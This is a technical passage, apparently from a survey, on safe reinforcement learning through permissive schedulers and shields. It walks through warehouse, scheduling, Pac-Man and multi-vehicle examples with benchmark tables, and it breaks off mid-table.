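Suppose that, in the example, $a$ costs 4, $b$ costs 5, $c$ costs 1 and $d$ costs 6. The robot does not know these illustrative costs, and the lower limit for each is 0. The loop could run as follows:

| Round | Open actions | Cheapest safe scheduler so far | Upper bound | Lower bound |
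|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ and $b$, then $d$ | $b$, then $d$ | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | $b$, then $c$ | $b$, then $c$ | 5.4 | 4.6 |

In the first round the robot learns the costs of $a$, $b$ and $d$. The lower bound comes from the unsafe combination of $a$ and $c$, with the cost of $c$ still set to 0. In the second round the robot learns that $c$ costs 1, which raises this bound to 4.6. The only safe scheduler left is $a$ followed by $d$. The program can compute its cost, $4 + 0.6\cdot 6 = 7.6$, from the costs already learned, so it excludes this scheduler without sending the robot out. The solver then finds no further solution, and the loop ends with the best safe deterministic scheduler, which costs 5.4. The bounds never meet because the scheduler that sets the lower bound is unsafe.

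### What "sound and complete" means

Junges and colleagues call the whole method sound and complete. It is sound because the encoding ensures that every scheduler it returns meets the safety specification. It is complete because a finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic schedulers, and each round excludes at least one. Every safe scheduler is also a permissive scheduler with one open action per state, so the solver can always find a solution while an unexcluded safe scheduler remains. In the worst case, however, the loop goes through all the safe schedulers, and there can be too many to try one by one.

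Completeness also requires that each learning phase finds the scheduler with the lowest expected cost in its set. The convergence theorem for Q-learning guarantees this only in the limit, but here the program, unlike a plain Q-learner, is given the transition probabilities. Each action also has a fixed cost in each state, so once the robot has taken every available action in every state it can reach, the program can calculate the expected costs exactly. A state that the robot reaches once in a million runs can still delay this for a long time.

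The guarantee also depends on the model. If the janitor does not move as modeled, the permissive scheduler may allow dangerous actions, and Q-learning will choose them if their costs are low. The loop does not correct for this because the robot's experience updates only the costs.

The constraints don't require the robot to reach the goal. A robot that stays in a safe corner forever satisfies them, so a permissive scheduler can close every route out of that corner. Maximizing the number of open actions can make this worse, because actions in states that the robot can never reach carry no risk. The solver can leave all of them open and achieve a high count by confining the robot to a few states. Junges and colleagues conclude that a measure of permissiveness should count only reachable states. When they tried to make the solver keep certain states reachable, its performance dropped drastically.

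### The two-route warehouse

Suppose again that the robot may collide on at most 2% of trips. The shelf is the only state with a choice, so there are three deterministic permissive schedulers, which allow only the corridor, only the detour, or both. The corridor has a 5% risk of collision, so only the detour-only scheduler meets the limit. Allowing both routes fails because the robot could then take the corridor on every trip.

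The robot drives the detour and learns that it takes 10 minutes. Once the program excludes this scheduler, the solver finds no other solution, so the loop ends after one round with a scheduler that never collides. This scheduler uses none of the 2% risk that the specification allows, and it takes 3.2 minutes longer per trip than the 6.8-minute mixture that takes the corridor on 40% of trips. The robot also never learns how long the corridor takes.

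A permissive scheduler can recover this time by including randomised choices. At the shelf, it could offer the detour and a draw that selects the corridor with probability 0.4. Any mixture of the two has a risk of at most 0.02, and Q-learning would find that the draw is faster. Junges and colleagues outline an extension of this kind, with a fixed number of randomised options per state and their probabilities as additional unknowns. Constraint 4 then multiplies the unknown probability of choosing an action by the unknown risk $p_{s'}$ at the next state, which makes the constraint nonlinear and much harder to solve.

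### Three robot benchmarks

Junges and colleagues tested a prototype on three kinds of model. The first is the janitor's grid, here 5 by 5. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill follows a straight line. It is more likely to drift at higher speeds, and the bad states are those in which it has drifted too far. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not move too far without contacting its controller through two unreliable channels. Each attempt to communicate uses far more energy than a move.

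The table shows the first and last reported rounds for each model. The optimum is the lowest expected cost over all safe schedulers, a value that would be unavailable to a robot in the field. Times are cumulative and cover computing the permissive schedulers. The team simulated the robot, and the simulation and learning took negligible time.

| Model | States | $\lambda$ | Optimum | Round | Time (seconds) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
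|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 1 | 813 | 84 | 88.6 |
| | | | | 2 | 2,578 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 1 | 41 | 715.4 | 717.1 |
| | | | | 13 | 306 | 715.9 | 716.5 |
| Line, larger | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 1 | 304 | 964.8 | 968.2 |
| | | | | 8 | 738 | 965.6 | 966.7 |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 113.3 |
| | | | | 3 | 105 | 0.3 | 57.3 |
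| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 1 | 15 | 0.42 | 163.1 |
| | | | | 7 | 1,319 | 0.42 | 78.2 |

In the janitor model, the first permissive scheduler already contained an optimal safe scheduler. The program could not confirm this because its lower bound of 84 did not account for safety. A second round took 29 minutes and changed neither bound. In the line models, the first round came within 0.3% of the optimum, and later rounds narrowed the gap only slightly. In both cases, making the first set locally maximal was worth the effort.

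The explorer's first permissive schedulers were quick to compute but poor. In the larger model, the best scheduler used more than twice as much energy as the optimum after one round and still used about 7% more than the optimum after seven rounds. The lower bound was almost useless, since an explorer that never communicates uses very little energy. The bounds alone showed only that the optimum lay between 0.42 and 78.2.

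Junges and colleagues suggest computing the lower bound over safe schedulers only, using multi-objective model checking, which handles a cost and a risk limit together. In the warehouse, this would raise the bound from 2 minutes to 6.8 if the program knew both travel times. The higher bound could let the loop stop sooner, though it would not improve the scheduler.

These models are small, but the first round for the 625-state janitor model took nearly 14 minutes on a laptop of the time. COOL-MC handled far larger models, but checking one trained scheduler is simpler than choosing which actions to allow.

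### Earlier and later work on permissive schedulers

The method combines two earlier lines of research. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015; shorter version first published in 2014), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues compute permissive schedulers for systems with known rewards. They wanted controllers that could cope if an action became unavailable during operation or a new requirement made some actions preferable. Their models are games in which the controller must meet its specification whatever an opponent does.

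In one example, a robot must reach a location in at most five moves on average while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the permissive scheduler can allow both at the start. It forbids only one action, a move north later on.

Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty for disallowing each action and look for the permissive scheduler with the lowest total penalty. They prove that deciding whether a given total is achievable is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items to pack within a weight limit. Choosing actions under a safety limit is similar because each allowed action may use up part of the permitted risk. Their mixed-integer linear programming solver finds better permissive schedulers as it runs, so a designer can stop it early and still have one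 that meets the specification.

The other precursor, *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015), already combines permissive strategies with reinforcement learning for controllers that must obey temporal-logic rules. Junges and colleagues applied this combination to systems with random movement and a limit on the probability of failure.

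In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) keep the earlier constraint encoding but require only an interval for each transition probability, not its exact value. Every compliant scheduler must meet the specification for all values in the intervals. In their example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It can make one fast move, which succeeds with probability about 0.78, or take a slower route in two moves. Both options are allowed if each probability can be off by 0.05, but only the fast move is allowed if each can be off by 0.1.

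Huynh and colleagues also reused the vehicle navigation model from Junges and colleagues. In versions with 279, 411 and 567 states, their faster encoding took 0.6, 46 and 2,565 seconds to find the permissive scheduler with the most open actions. The permissive scheduler kept about 97% of the actions in states where the vehicle had a choice, compared with 33% for a single scheduler. The same encoding solved an obstacle-avoidance model with 113,036 states in 3.2 seconds, but almost every state in that model has only one action, so there are few decisions. A warehouse model with 11,012 states and several thousand decisions took 0.7 seconds, so neither the number of states nor the number of decisions alone determines the running time.

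Heck and colleagues start from a rule that allows only the safest actions, rather than searching for the most permissive set. They then go through a record of what an agent tried to do and allow each recorded choice if the whole set of allowed choices stays within the limit. The memoryless version of their rule is essentially a permissive scheduler when the agent's choices are deterministic. They use the rule as a shield, the run-time counterpart of a permissive scheduler.

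## Shields that allow no violation

A permissive scheduler lists what the robot may do in each state. A shield applies such a list while the robot runs, and it works with any learner, including a neural network. In a 2017 preprint and a shorter 2018 conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues adapted earlier work on enforcing safety rules in running systems to reinforcement learning. Their shields enforce the strictest specification, $\lambda = 0$, from the first step of learning.

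### The safety game

A program computes the shield from two inputs. One is a safety rule in temporal logic, which the program translates into an automaton with a "broken" mode, as with the low-battery rule. The other is a coarse model of the environment, which lists what may happen after each action but gives no probabilities or rewards. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. It can even represent an environment with infinitely many states, as long as it includes everything the real environment may do.

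The program combines the two inputs into a game between the robot and its environment. Each game state pairs a mode of the automaton with a state of the coarse model. The robot picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the robot loses if the game ever enters a bad state. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the underlying step as replacing probabilities with possibilities. This loses nothing when $\lambda = 0$, because a bad outcome breaks the specification even if its probability is one in a million.

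If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as a win for the robot, and the shield guarantees nothing from that moment on.

### Working backwards from the violation

Avoiding bad states one step ahead is not enough. The shield must also keep the robot out of doomed states, such as that of a car too close to a cliff to stop in time. The program finds these states by working backwards. Let $\text{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. The set of lost states starts with the bad states, $L_0 = T$, and grows by

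$$L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \text{Post}(s,a) \text{ contains a state in } L_k \,\}.$$

A state joins the set if the environment has a reply to every action that leads into the set. When a round adds nothing, the program stops, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, and the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$:

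$$\theta(s) = \{\, a : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because the program adds any state without one to the lost states. A robot that starts in $W$ and takes only allowed actions therefore never leaves $W$.

This simplifies the earlier calculation of the least probability of reaching $T$ by checking only whether that probability is zero. It gives an exact answer after finitely many rounds, so the problems with stopping rules and rounding do not arise.

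### A task scheduler with a mandatory job

For example, an inspection robot with one processor must prepare a status report on request. The report takes 1 or 2 time units and is due 3 units after the request. The robot can also run an optional imaging job, which earns a reward for every unit it runs. The safety rule is that the report never misses its deadline. The coarse model contains only the two possible lengths of the report, and the robot learns which one applies after one unit, when the report either finishes or doesn't.

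| Units left | Status report | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not started | report or imaging |
| 2 | not started | report |
| 2 | one unit done, unfinished | report or imaging |
| 1 | not started | nothing; the state is lost |
| 1 | one unit done, unfinished | report |
| 1 or 2 | finished | imaging |
| 0 | unfinished | nothing; the deadline has passed |

The backward algorithm starts from the last row. The first round adds the state with 1 unit left and the report not started, because the report may need 2 units. The second round checks the state with 2 units left and the report not started. Imaging leads from there into the lost state, but starting the report does not, so the state stays in $W$ with starting the report as its only allowed action. This round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

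In the worst case the robot has one spare unit. If it spends this unit on imaging at the start, the shield blocks imaging until the report finishes. If it works on the report first and the report needs a second unit, the robot may still spend one unit on imaging before finishing the report.

The shield reduces imaging time only slightly in this example. Suppose only one report in a hundred takes 2 units. A task scheduler that images for 2 units and then starts the report gets 2 units of imaging per request and misses 1% of its deadlines. With the shield, it can image for 1 unit, complete the report and use any time left for more images. It then averages 1.99 units of imaging and misses no deadlines. The loss would be larger if the light were good only in the first 2 units, because the shielded robot could use just one of them for imaging.

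A shield built on an adversarial model can also block nearly everything. If the engineers cannot rule out a report that takes 3 units, the shield blocks all imaging until the report finishes, however rare such reports are. If they cannot rule out 4 units, no shield exists, because no choice of actions guarantees safety even from the starting state. Widening the model as a precaution reduces performance, but narrowing it may leave out an event that really happens.

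Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must keep its new position for at least three seconds. In the model, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The game has 602 states: one for each combination of 100 water levels and 6 modes of the rule, an error state, and a state for events outside the model. The shield enforces two limits that nobody had to work out by hand. It prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water is low, it opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres.

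### Offering a list or correcting a choice

The preprint describes two ways of connecting the shield to the learner. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield lists the safe actions before each decision, and the learner picks one. In post-posed shielding, the learner picks an action first, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. The conference paper covers only post-posed shielding.

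A shield that lists the safe actions requires a learner that can choose from a set that changes from step to step. A shield that corrects unsafe actions requires nothing of the learner, so a designer can add one to a finished scheduler that no longer learns. However, the replacement action may be a poor choice, because the shield does not use the rewards. The learner can therefore submit a ranking, such as its top three actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield picks another action itself only if all three are unsafe.

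### Q-values after a correction

When the shield replaces the learner's proposed action, Q-learning updates the entry for the executed action as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer choose whether the proposed action receives a penalty or the same reward as the executed action.

Suppose that in the inspection example every unit without imaging costs 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and a report is equally likely to take 1 or 2 units. The robot has spent the first unit on imaging and proposes imaging again, but the shield makes it start the report instead. The entry for the report in this state converges to 1.5, which is 1 for the current unit plus a one-half chance of another. If imaging receives the same reward, its entry also converges to 1.5. This tie is harmless while the shield is in place, because both choices lead to the same action. With a penalty of 50 for each correction, the entry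 for imaging converges to a much higher cost, and the learner then proposes imaging only when it explores.

The shield has to stay after training in either case. If the entries tie and the designer removes the shield, the robot may choose imaging, and half of the reports would then miss their deadline. A penalty makes that choice less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee a final scheduler without unsafe actions. For example, the learner may never have proposed the unsafe action in some rarely visited state, and so never have been penalized for it there. The problem is more obvious with a list, because the program never updates the entry for a blocked action. If that entry started at 0, it is still 0 when training ends, which is lower than the report's 1.5, so the robot would choose the blocked action without the shield. A designer who wants to remove the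 shield has to check the scheduler with a model checker, like any other trained scheduler.

### When Q-learning still converges

The convergence theorem applies to a finite MDP with fixed probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a finite environment and its shield together form such an MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the shield. If the shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions, this product MDP omits the blocked ones. If the shield instead corrects the learner's choices, the blocked actions remain, but each has the same effects as its replacement. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on the product MDP, and Q-learning finds the optimal scheduler among those that the shield allows.

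The argument holds under two conditions. First, the learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For the water tank, this means knowing how long the valve has been in its current position, because the shield's corrections at a given water level can depend on that time. In a grid where the only rule is to avoid collisions, the robot's observation may already determine the shield's state, so the learner needs nothing more. Second, the replacement for each unsafe choice must be fixed or drawn from a fixed probability distribution. If the designer changed the replacement rule during training, the learner would face an environment whose probabilities keep shifting.

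The theorem still requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. Without a shield, this meant infinitely many collisions in the warehouse corridor. A shielded robot executes only safe actions, so it can meet the requirement without an accident. Replacing the table with a neural network still removes the convergence guarantee, but the safety guarantee remains because the shield checks each action regardless of how the learner chose it.

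### Why the shield does not block a safe agent

In the example by Junges and colleagues, actions $a$ and $c$ each belonged to a safe scheduler, but together they exceeded the limit of 0.3 because each added some risk. With $\lambda = 0$, no risk is allowed, so an action is safe only if all its outcomes lie in $W$, regardless of what the robot chooses in other states. The robot can therefore mix actions from different safe schedulers without becoming unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues write that there is a unique most permissive shield, the union of all shields.

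This shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe in the model. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a lost state, from which every scheduler reaches $T$ with a positive probability within finitely many steps. An agent that took such an action would therefore have a positive probability of a violation, so it would not be safe. For $\lambda$ above 0, a shield cannot in general both ensure safety and avoid interfering with safe agents.

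The agent has to be safe in the shield's coarse model of the environment, so the shield can block actions that are safe in the real one. If every status report actually takes 1 unit, a robot that images for two units never misses a deadline, but a shield built for reports of up to 2 units would still block this. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield can't avoid such blocking with the information it has. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, where the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. The designer can reduce unnecessary blocking only by supplying a more precise model.

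### The 2018 experiments

The conference paper tests correcting shields in five simulated tasks:

| Task | Learner | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visits regions of a 9-by-9 grid in order | Q-learning with a table | under 2 seconds |
| Same on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle | Q-learning with a table | under 2 seconds |
| Car drives around a block | deep Q-network | 2 seconds |
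| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | under 1 second |
| Pac-Man on an 18-by-5 grid with one ghost | approximate Q-learning | under 7 seconds |

In the 9-by-9 grid, only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. According to the preprint, the unshielded robot that faced a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, whereas the shielded robot and the other unshielded robot did. The shielded robot also learned faster. It ranked three actions, which let it update up to four table entries after a single unsafe proposal. In the 15-by-9 grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. The others settled on worse paths, so penalising corrections can reduce performance.

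The shielded car never crashed and learned more quickly than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the water tank, all learners found an optimal policy, but those with a shield needed much less time. The shielded Pac-Man cleared the maze from the first episode on.

The shields took only seconds to compute because they leave out most of the detail in the environment. The car drives in an area of 480 by 480 pixels and can point in any direction, but its shield needs only eight sensor readings, each of which indicates whether a wall is less than 60 pixels away. In the preprint, Alshiekh and colleagues took this further by shielding a learner in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. The learner received only the screen images. The shield used the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers to make the submarine surface before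 its oxygen ran out, and to stop it surfacing too early without any divers. The score was about the same with and without the shield, but only the shielded learner followed both rules.

These results come from simulations, and in the grid worlds the shield's model matched the environment exactly. They show that a correct shield can speed up learning. The opponent in the later MiniGrid Safe experiment also sped up learning. The simulations did not test how often a designer would get the model right for a real robot.

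### Listing unsafe actions by hand

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, argue that game-based shields require too much preparation, because the designer has to supply a model and a formal rule, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. In their alternative, the designer lists actions that are unsafe or can never be part of an optimal solution, and the shield replaces them. This requires no model or advance computation. They restrict their analysis to deterministic environments and assume that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward.

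The list can be incomplete, because the learner can generalise from the unsafe actions it meets. But the guarantee does not cover unsafe actions the designer left out, since the robot may have to take one before it learns to avoid it. In the inspection example, a designer would easily see that imaging in the last unit is unsafe while the report is unfinished. But the violation becomes unavoidable one unit earlier, if the robot continues imaging when it has not started the report. The backward algorithm finds such mistakes automatically, and they are harder to spot by hand when they occur many steps before the violation. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that needing a model is the main drawback of shielding, but argue that no method can do without one if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

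### Hard and soft tasks at scale

In *Safe Learning for Near Optimal Scheduling*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues apply these ideas to processors with many tasks. Each task produces a new job from time to time. The designer knows each job's deadline, its possible lengths and the possible times until the next job, but not the probabilities of these lengths and times. The tasks are again either hard, with strict deadlines, or soft, with a penalty for each missed deadline.

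The program can solve the safety game using only the possible values, so it can compute the full set of safe choices before it knows any probabilities. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call this set the most general safe scheduler. The robot then learns the probabilities as it runs, without risking a hard deadline. Safety can slow this learning. In one of their examples, a hard task arrives every 4 ticks and needs the processor for the first 2 ticks after each arrival. A soft task arrives every 3 ticks, takes 1 or 2 ticks and must finish within 2 ticks of arriving. The processor can guarantee to complete only one in four soft jobs, those that arrive at ticks 6, 18, 30 and so on, but these are enough to learn how long soft jobs take.

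A safe task scheduler can still perform poorly. In another example, a hard job of 1 tick and a soft job of 1 or 2 ticks arrive together every 3 ticks, both with a deadline of 2 ticks. The soft job takes 2 ticks with probability 0.6, and missing its deadline incurs a penalty of 10. The best safe scheduler runs both jobs and misses the soft deadline only when the soft job takes 2 ticks, for an average penalty of 2 per tick. A scheduler that never runs the soft job is equally safe, but its average penalty is 3.33 per tick.

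Finding the best safe scheduler is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Storm timed out on a system with five soft tasks and about a million states. For larger systems, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current state and picks the action with the best average result. They restrict the search to safe choices using either the most general safe scheduler or earliest-deadline-first, an old rule that always runs the hard job with the nearest deadline and runs soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. This rule meets all hard deadlines whenever any scheduler can and requires no advance computation, but it is stricter than necessary. In the inspection example, it would rule out imaging in the first unit, which the shield allows.

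They compared tree search with deep Q-learning under the same two restrictions, and also trained deep Q-learners that had only a very high penalty for missing a hard deadline. The table gives the average cost over 600 steps for some of the systems:

| Hard and soft tasks | States | Optimum | Tree search, most general | Tree search, earliest deadline | Deep Q, penalty only | Deep Q, most general | Deep Q, earliest deadline |
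|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $10^4$ | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 3 | $10^5$ | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 | missed | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 1 | $10^4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | missed | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 5 | $10^{10}$ | timed out | 1.93 | 2.14 | missed | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 and 12 | $10^{30}$ | timed out | 1.2 | 1.3 | missed | 2.68 | 2.87 |

"Missed" means that the deep Q-learner missed at least one hard deadline. It did so in six of the eight systems with hard tasks, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues report that neither longer training nor higher penalties solved the problem. Tree search with only a penalty missed no hard deadlines in these runs, but it also had no safety guarantee, and its costs were well above those of the restricted searches.

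With a shield, deep Q-learning did about as well as tree search on small systems and much worse on large ones. Earliest-deadline-first was usually only slightly worse than the most general safe scheduler, so it is a reasonable substitute when there are so many hard tasks that solving the safety game takes too much computation. The soft tasks can be left out of the game because the processor can interrupt them at any tick, so even a system with $10^{30}$ states can have a shield.

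The tree search explored 500 nodes at each step, looked 30 steps ahead and started each node with 100 simulations. This took between one and four minutes on a laptop, which is far too slow for a real processor, though the team expects optimised code to be substantially faster. A trained network, by contrast, needs little computation per decision.

*Correctness Learning* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses verification differently, to train a scheduler that assigns workshop jobs to equipment and transport vehicles. After a training round that completes all tasks, a proof assistant analyses the resulting schedule, and the learner earns a higher reward the more closely its task priorities match those of good past schedules. This improved four existing learning algorithms by averages of 1.6% to 8.4%. But verification affects only the reward and blocks no actions, so it doesn't provide the kind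 of guarantee a shield does.

### Shields for several robots

The safety game grows quickly with the number of robots. If one robot has 100 possible positions, three have a million combinations and five have ten billion. Brorholt and colleagues measured the effect on a line of cars. Every second, each car chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and it must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. They tried to compute one central shield for three cars, only two of which they controlled. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete.

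A central shield would also require the cars to communicate constantly. But a car in the middle of the line cannot have a separate shield based on its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, because the adversary in the game wins from every state. The car behind may do anything, including crash into the middle car. Both cars then come to a standstill, and the middle car, now damaged, can no longer avoid the car in front, which might reverse.

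Brorholt and colleagues solve this by computing each shield on the assumption that other shields' guarantees hold. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that the car never hits the one in front. When the program computes the next car's shield, it removes that collision from the adversary's options, and a shield then exists. The same step works for every car up the line. Each shield can rely only on guarantees from cars behind it, which prevents circular arguments in which two shields depend on each other. The program coordinates the shields while computing them, so the cars do not have to communicate on the road.

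For a reduced problem with a maximum gap of 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds. Since all the cars are alike, the team could reuse it for nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

The cars can also learn one at a time, but in the opposite order. Each car's reward depends on the gap in front of it, so the program trains the car directly behind the leader first, then works backwards. This method reduced the sum of the gaps to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving under the same shields. A central learner that chose all nine actions together barely improved on random driving. No shielded car violated the rule during the evaluation.

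Separate shields must forbid some combinations of actions that a central shield can allow, because those combinations are safe only when the cars coordinate. The designer must also find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as an art. Some groups of robots also have no natural order. Two warehouse robots that meet in a narrow aisle may each need the other to give way, and the designer then has to resolve this circular dependency, for example by giving one of them permanent priority.

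*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that addresses both limitations. The method starts from one safety rule for the whole group and searches for sets of individual obligations that together imply it. The robots then learn which of these verified sets allows the highest reward. In the aisle, one set might give priority to the first robot and another to the second, and the robots could learn which saves more time without risking a violation of the shared rule.

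## Shields that allow a small probability of violation

In the warehouse, a shield for $\lambda = 0$ would close the corridor permanently, and if every route carried some risk, no such shield would exist. A designer who accepts a small $\lambda$ wants a shield that lets the robot take some risk but keeps the probability of a violation at or below $\lambda$. Such a shield is much harder to build, because the bound covers all possible runs, while the shield has to decide from the current run alone.

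### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let $p_{\min}(s)$ be the least probability of reaching $T$ from state $s$. Let $p_{\min}(s,a)$ be the least probability after action $a$, which the robot achieves if it takes $a$ now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Their δ-shield allows $a$ if

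$$\delta \cdot p_{\min}(s,a) \le p_{\min}(s).$$

The designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, at 0.5 it allows actions with at most twice the risk of the safest one, and at 0 it blocks nothing. It always allows the safest action, so the robot is never left without one. The program stores the risks in a lookup table, so the designer can change $\delta$ while the robot runs. Jansen and colleagues lower $\delta$ temporarily when the robot stops making progress.

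In the two-route warehouse, the detour has a risk of 0, so the right-hand side is 0 and the corridor fails the test for every $\delta$ above 0. The δ-shield then behaves the same as a shield for $\lambda = 0$. If the detour had a risk of 0.01, the corridor would pass for every $\delta$ up to 0.2. Because the test does not include the bound $\lambda$, the robot could then take the corridor on every trip and collide on 5% of them, even if the designer wanted at most 2%.

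### Leaving rewards out of the safety model

The program needs a model to compute these risks, and a model of the whole task can be enormous. In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model records whether each dot is still there, so every dot doubles the number of states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch Pac-Man, so Jansen and colleagues leave them out of the safety model, which reduces one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. The learner still observes the dots and works out from the rewards how to collect them.

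A model with $10^{12}$ states is still too large to check at once, so the shield covers only the next ten steps. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of a violation would often be 1 whatever the player does, and small errors in the ghosts' modelled behaviour would add up. The short horizon also lets the program ignore distant ghosts and compute the table entries separately, from many models of about a million states each.

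To save more work, the program calculates the risk from each ghost separately and combines the results as if the ghosts were independent. This can underestimate the total risk, because the best way to avoid one ghost may lead towards another.

### Pac-Man and the forklifts

The team trained Q-learners for 300 episodes with and without the shield. Pac-Man earns 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches him.

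| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Share of episodes won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but a ghost still caught the shielded Pac-Man in 16% of episodes in the smallest maze and in almost all episodes in the largest. The other episodes ended when he cleared the maze. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to stop them from surrounding him.

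In the warehouse experiment, a forklift truck collects packages from the shelves and takes them to the exit while other trucks do the same. Some corridors are too narrow for two trucks to pass. The truck gains 20 points for loading a package and for delivering one, loses 1 per step, and gains 500 for finishing the job or loses 500 for a collision. The team shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is densest:

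| Crossings shielded | Average score | Share of episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. Even with eight, 29% of training episodes ended in a collision.

Both experiments used a simple learner. It estimated Q-values from a few features, such as the distance to the next package and whether another truck was one or three steps away. Its discount factor was 0.8, so a penalty of 500 for a collision ten steps ahead counted for only about 54. The shield supplied foresight that this learner lacked, so a stronger learner might gain less from it.

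### Tolerable risks that add up

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still break the specification with high probability, because $p_{\min}(s,a)$ is calculated as if all later choices were as safe as possible. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, which we can picture as a robot that passes two doorways and then a loading ramp. At each doorway, the robot can drive straight through, with a collision risk of 0.1, or stop and look first, which is safe. The ramp has a collision risk of 0.1 whatever the robot does, and any collision ends the run.

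If the robot looks at both doorways, its total risk is 0.1. If it drives through one of them without looking, the risk is $0.1 + 0.9\cdot 0.1 = 0.19$, and if it drives through both without looking, the risk is $0.1 + 0.9\cdot 0.19 = 0.271$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it may therefore skip one look but not two.

No δ-shield can enforce this. At either doorway, the least risk is 0.19 after driving straight through and 0.1 after looking, so the test has the same result at both. For $\delta$ up to about 0.526, the shield lets the robot drive through both doorways without looking, and for larger values it requires the robot to look at both. The error grows with the length of the route. With ten doorways, a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ would let the robot drive straight through all of them, for a total risk of 0.69.

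Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter test, which allows an action only if the risk stays within $\lambda$ even when all later choices are as dangerous as possible. This works well with two doorways. The robot must look at the first, because driving through could lead to a risk of 0.271, but it may take either action at the second. With three doorways, the risk could reach 0.271 even after the robot looks at the first, so the test blocks both actions there and the robot is stuck, although it could easily have met the bound by looking at all three.

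A better rule for the doorways has to take into account whether the robot has already skipped a look. Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield as a function of the run's history (the states so far and the choices made in them) and the agent's next proposed choice, which may be randomised. The function returns the choice that the robot carries out. It does not depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so a designer can attach a shield to any agent without inspecting it.

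### Why a safe shield must block some safe agents

At $\lambda = 0$, a shield can keep every agent safe without ever interfering with one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can do both, even one that remembers the entire run.

The five states can stand for a start, two aisles, a collision and a packing station. From the start, chance sends the robot to aisle 1 or aisle 2 with probability 0.5 each. In either aisle it can drive carefully and reach the station, or drive recklessly and collide for certain. The bound is $\lambda = 0.5$, which is unrealistic but keeps the numbers simple. Consider three agents:

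| Agent | In aisle 1 | In aisle 2 | Probability of a collision | Within the bound? |
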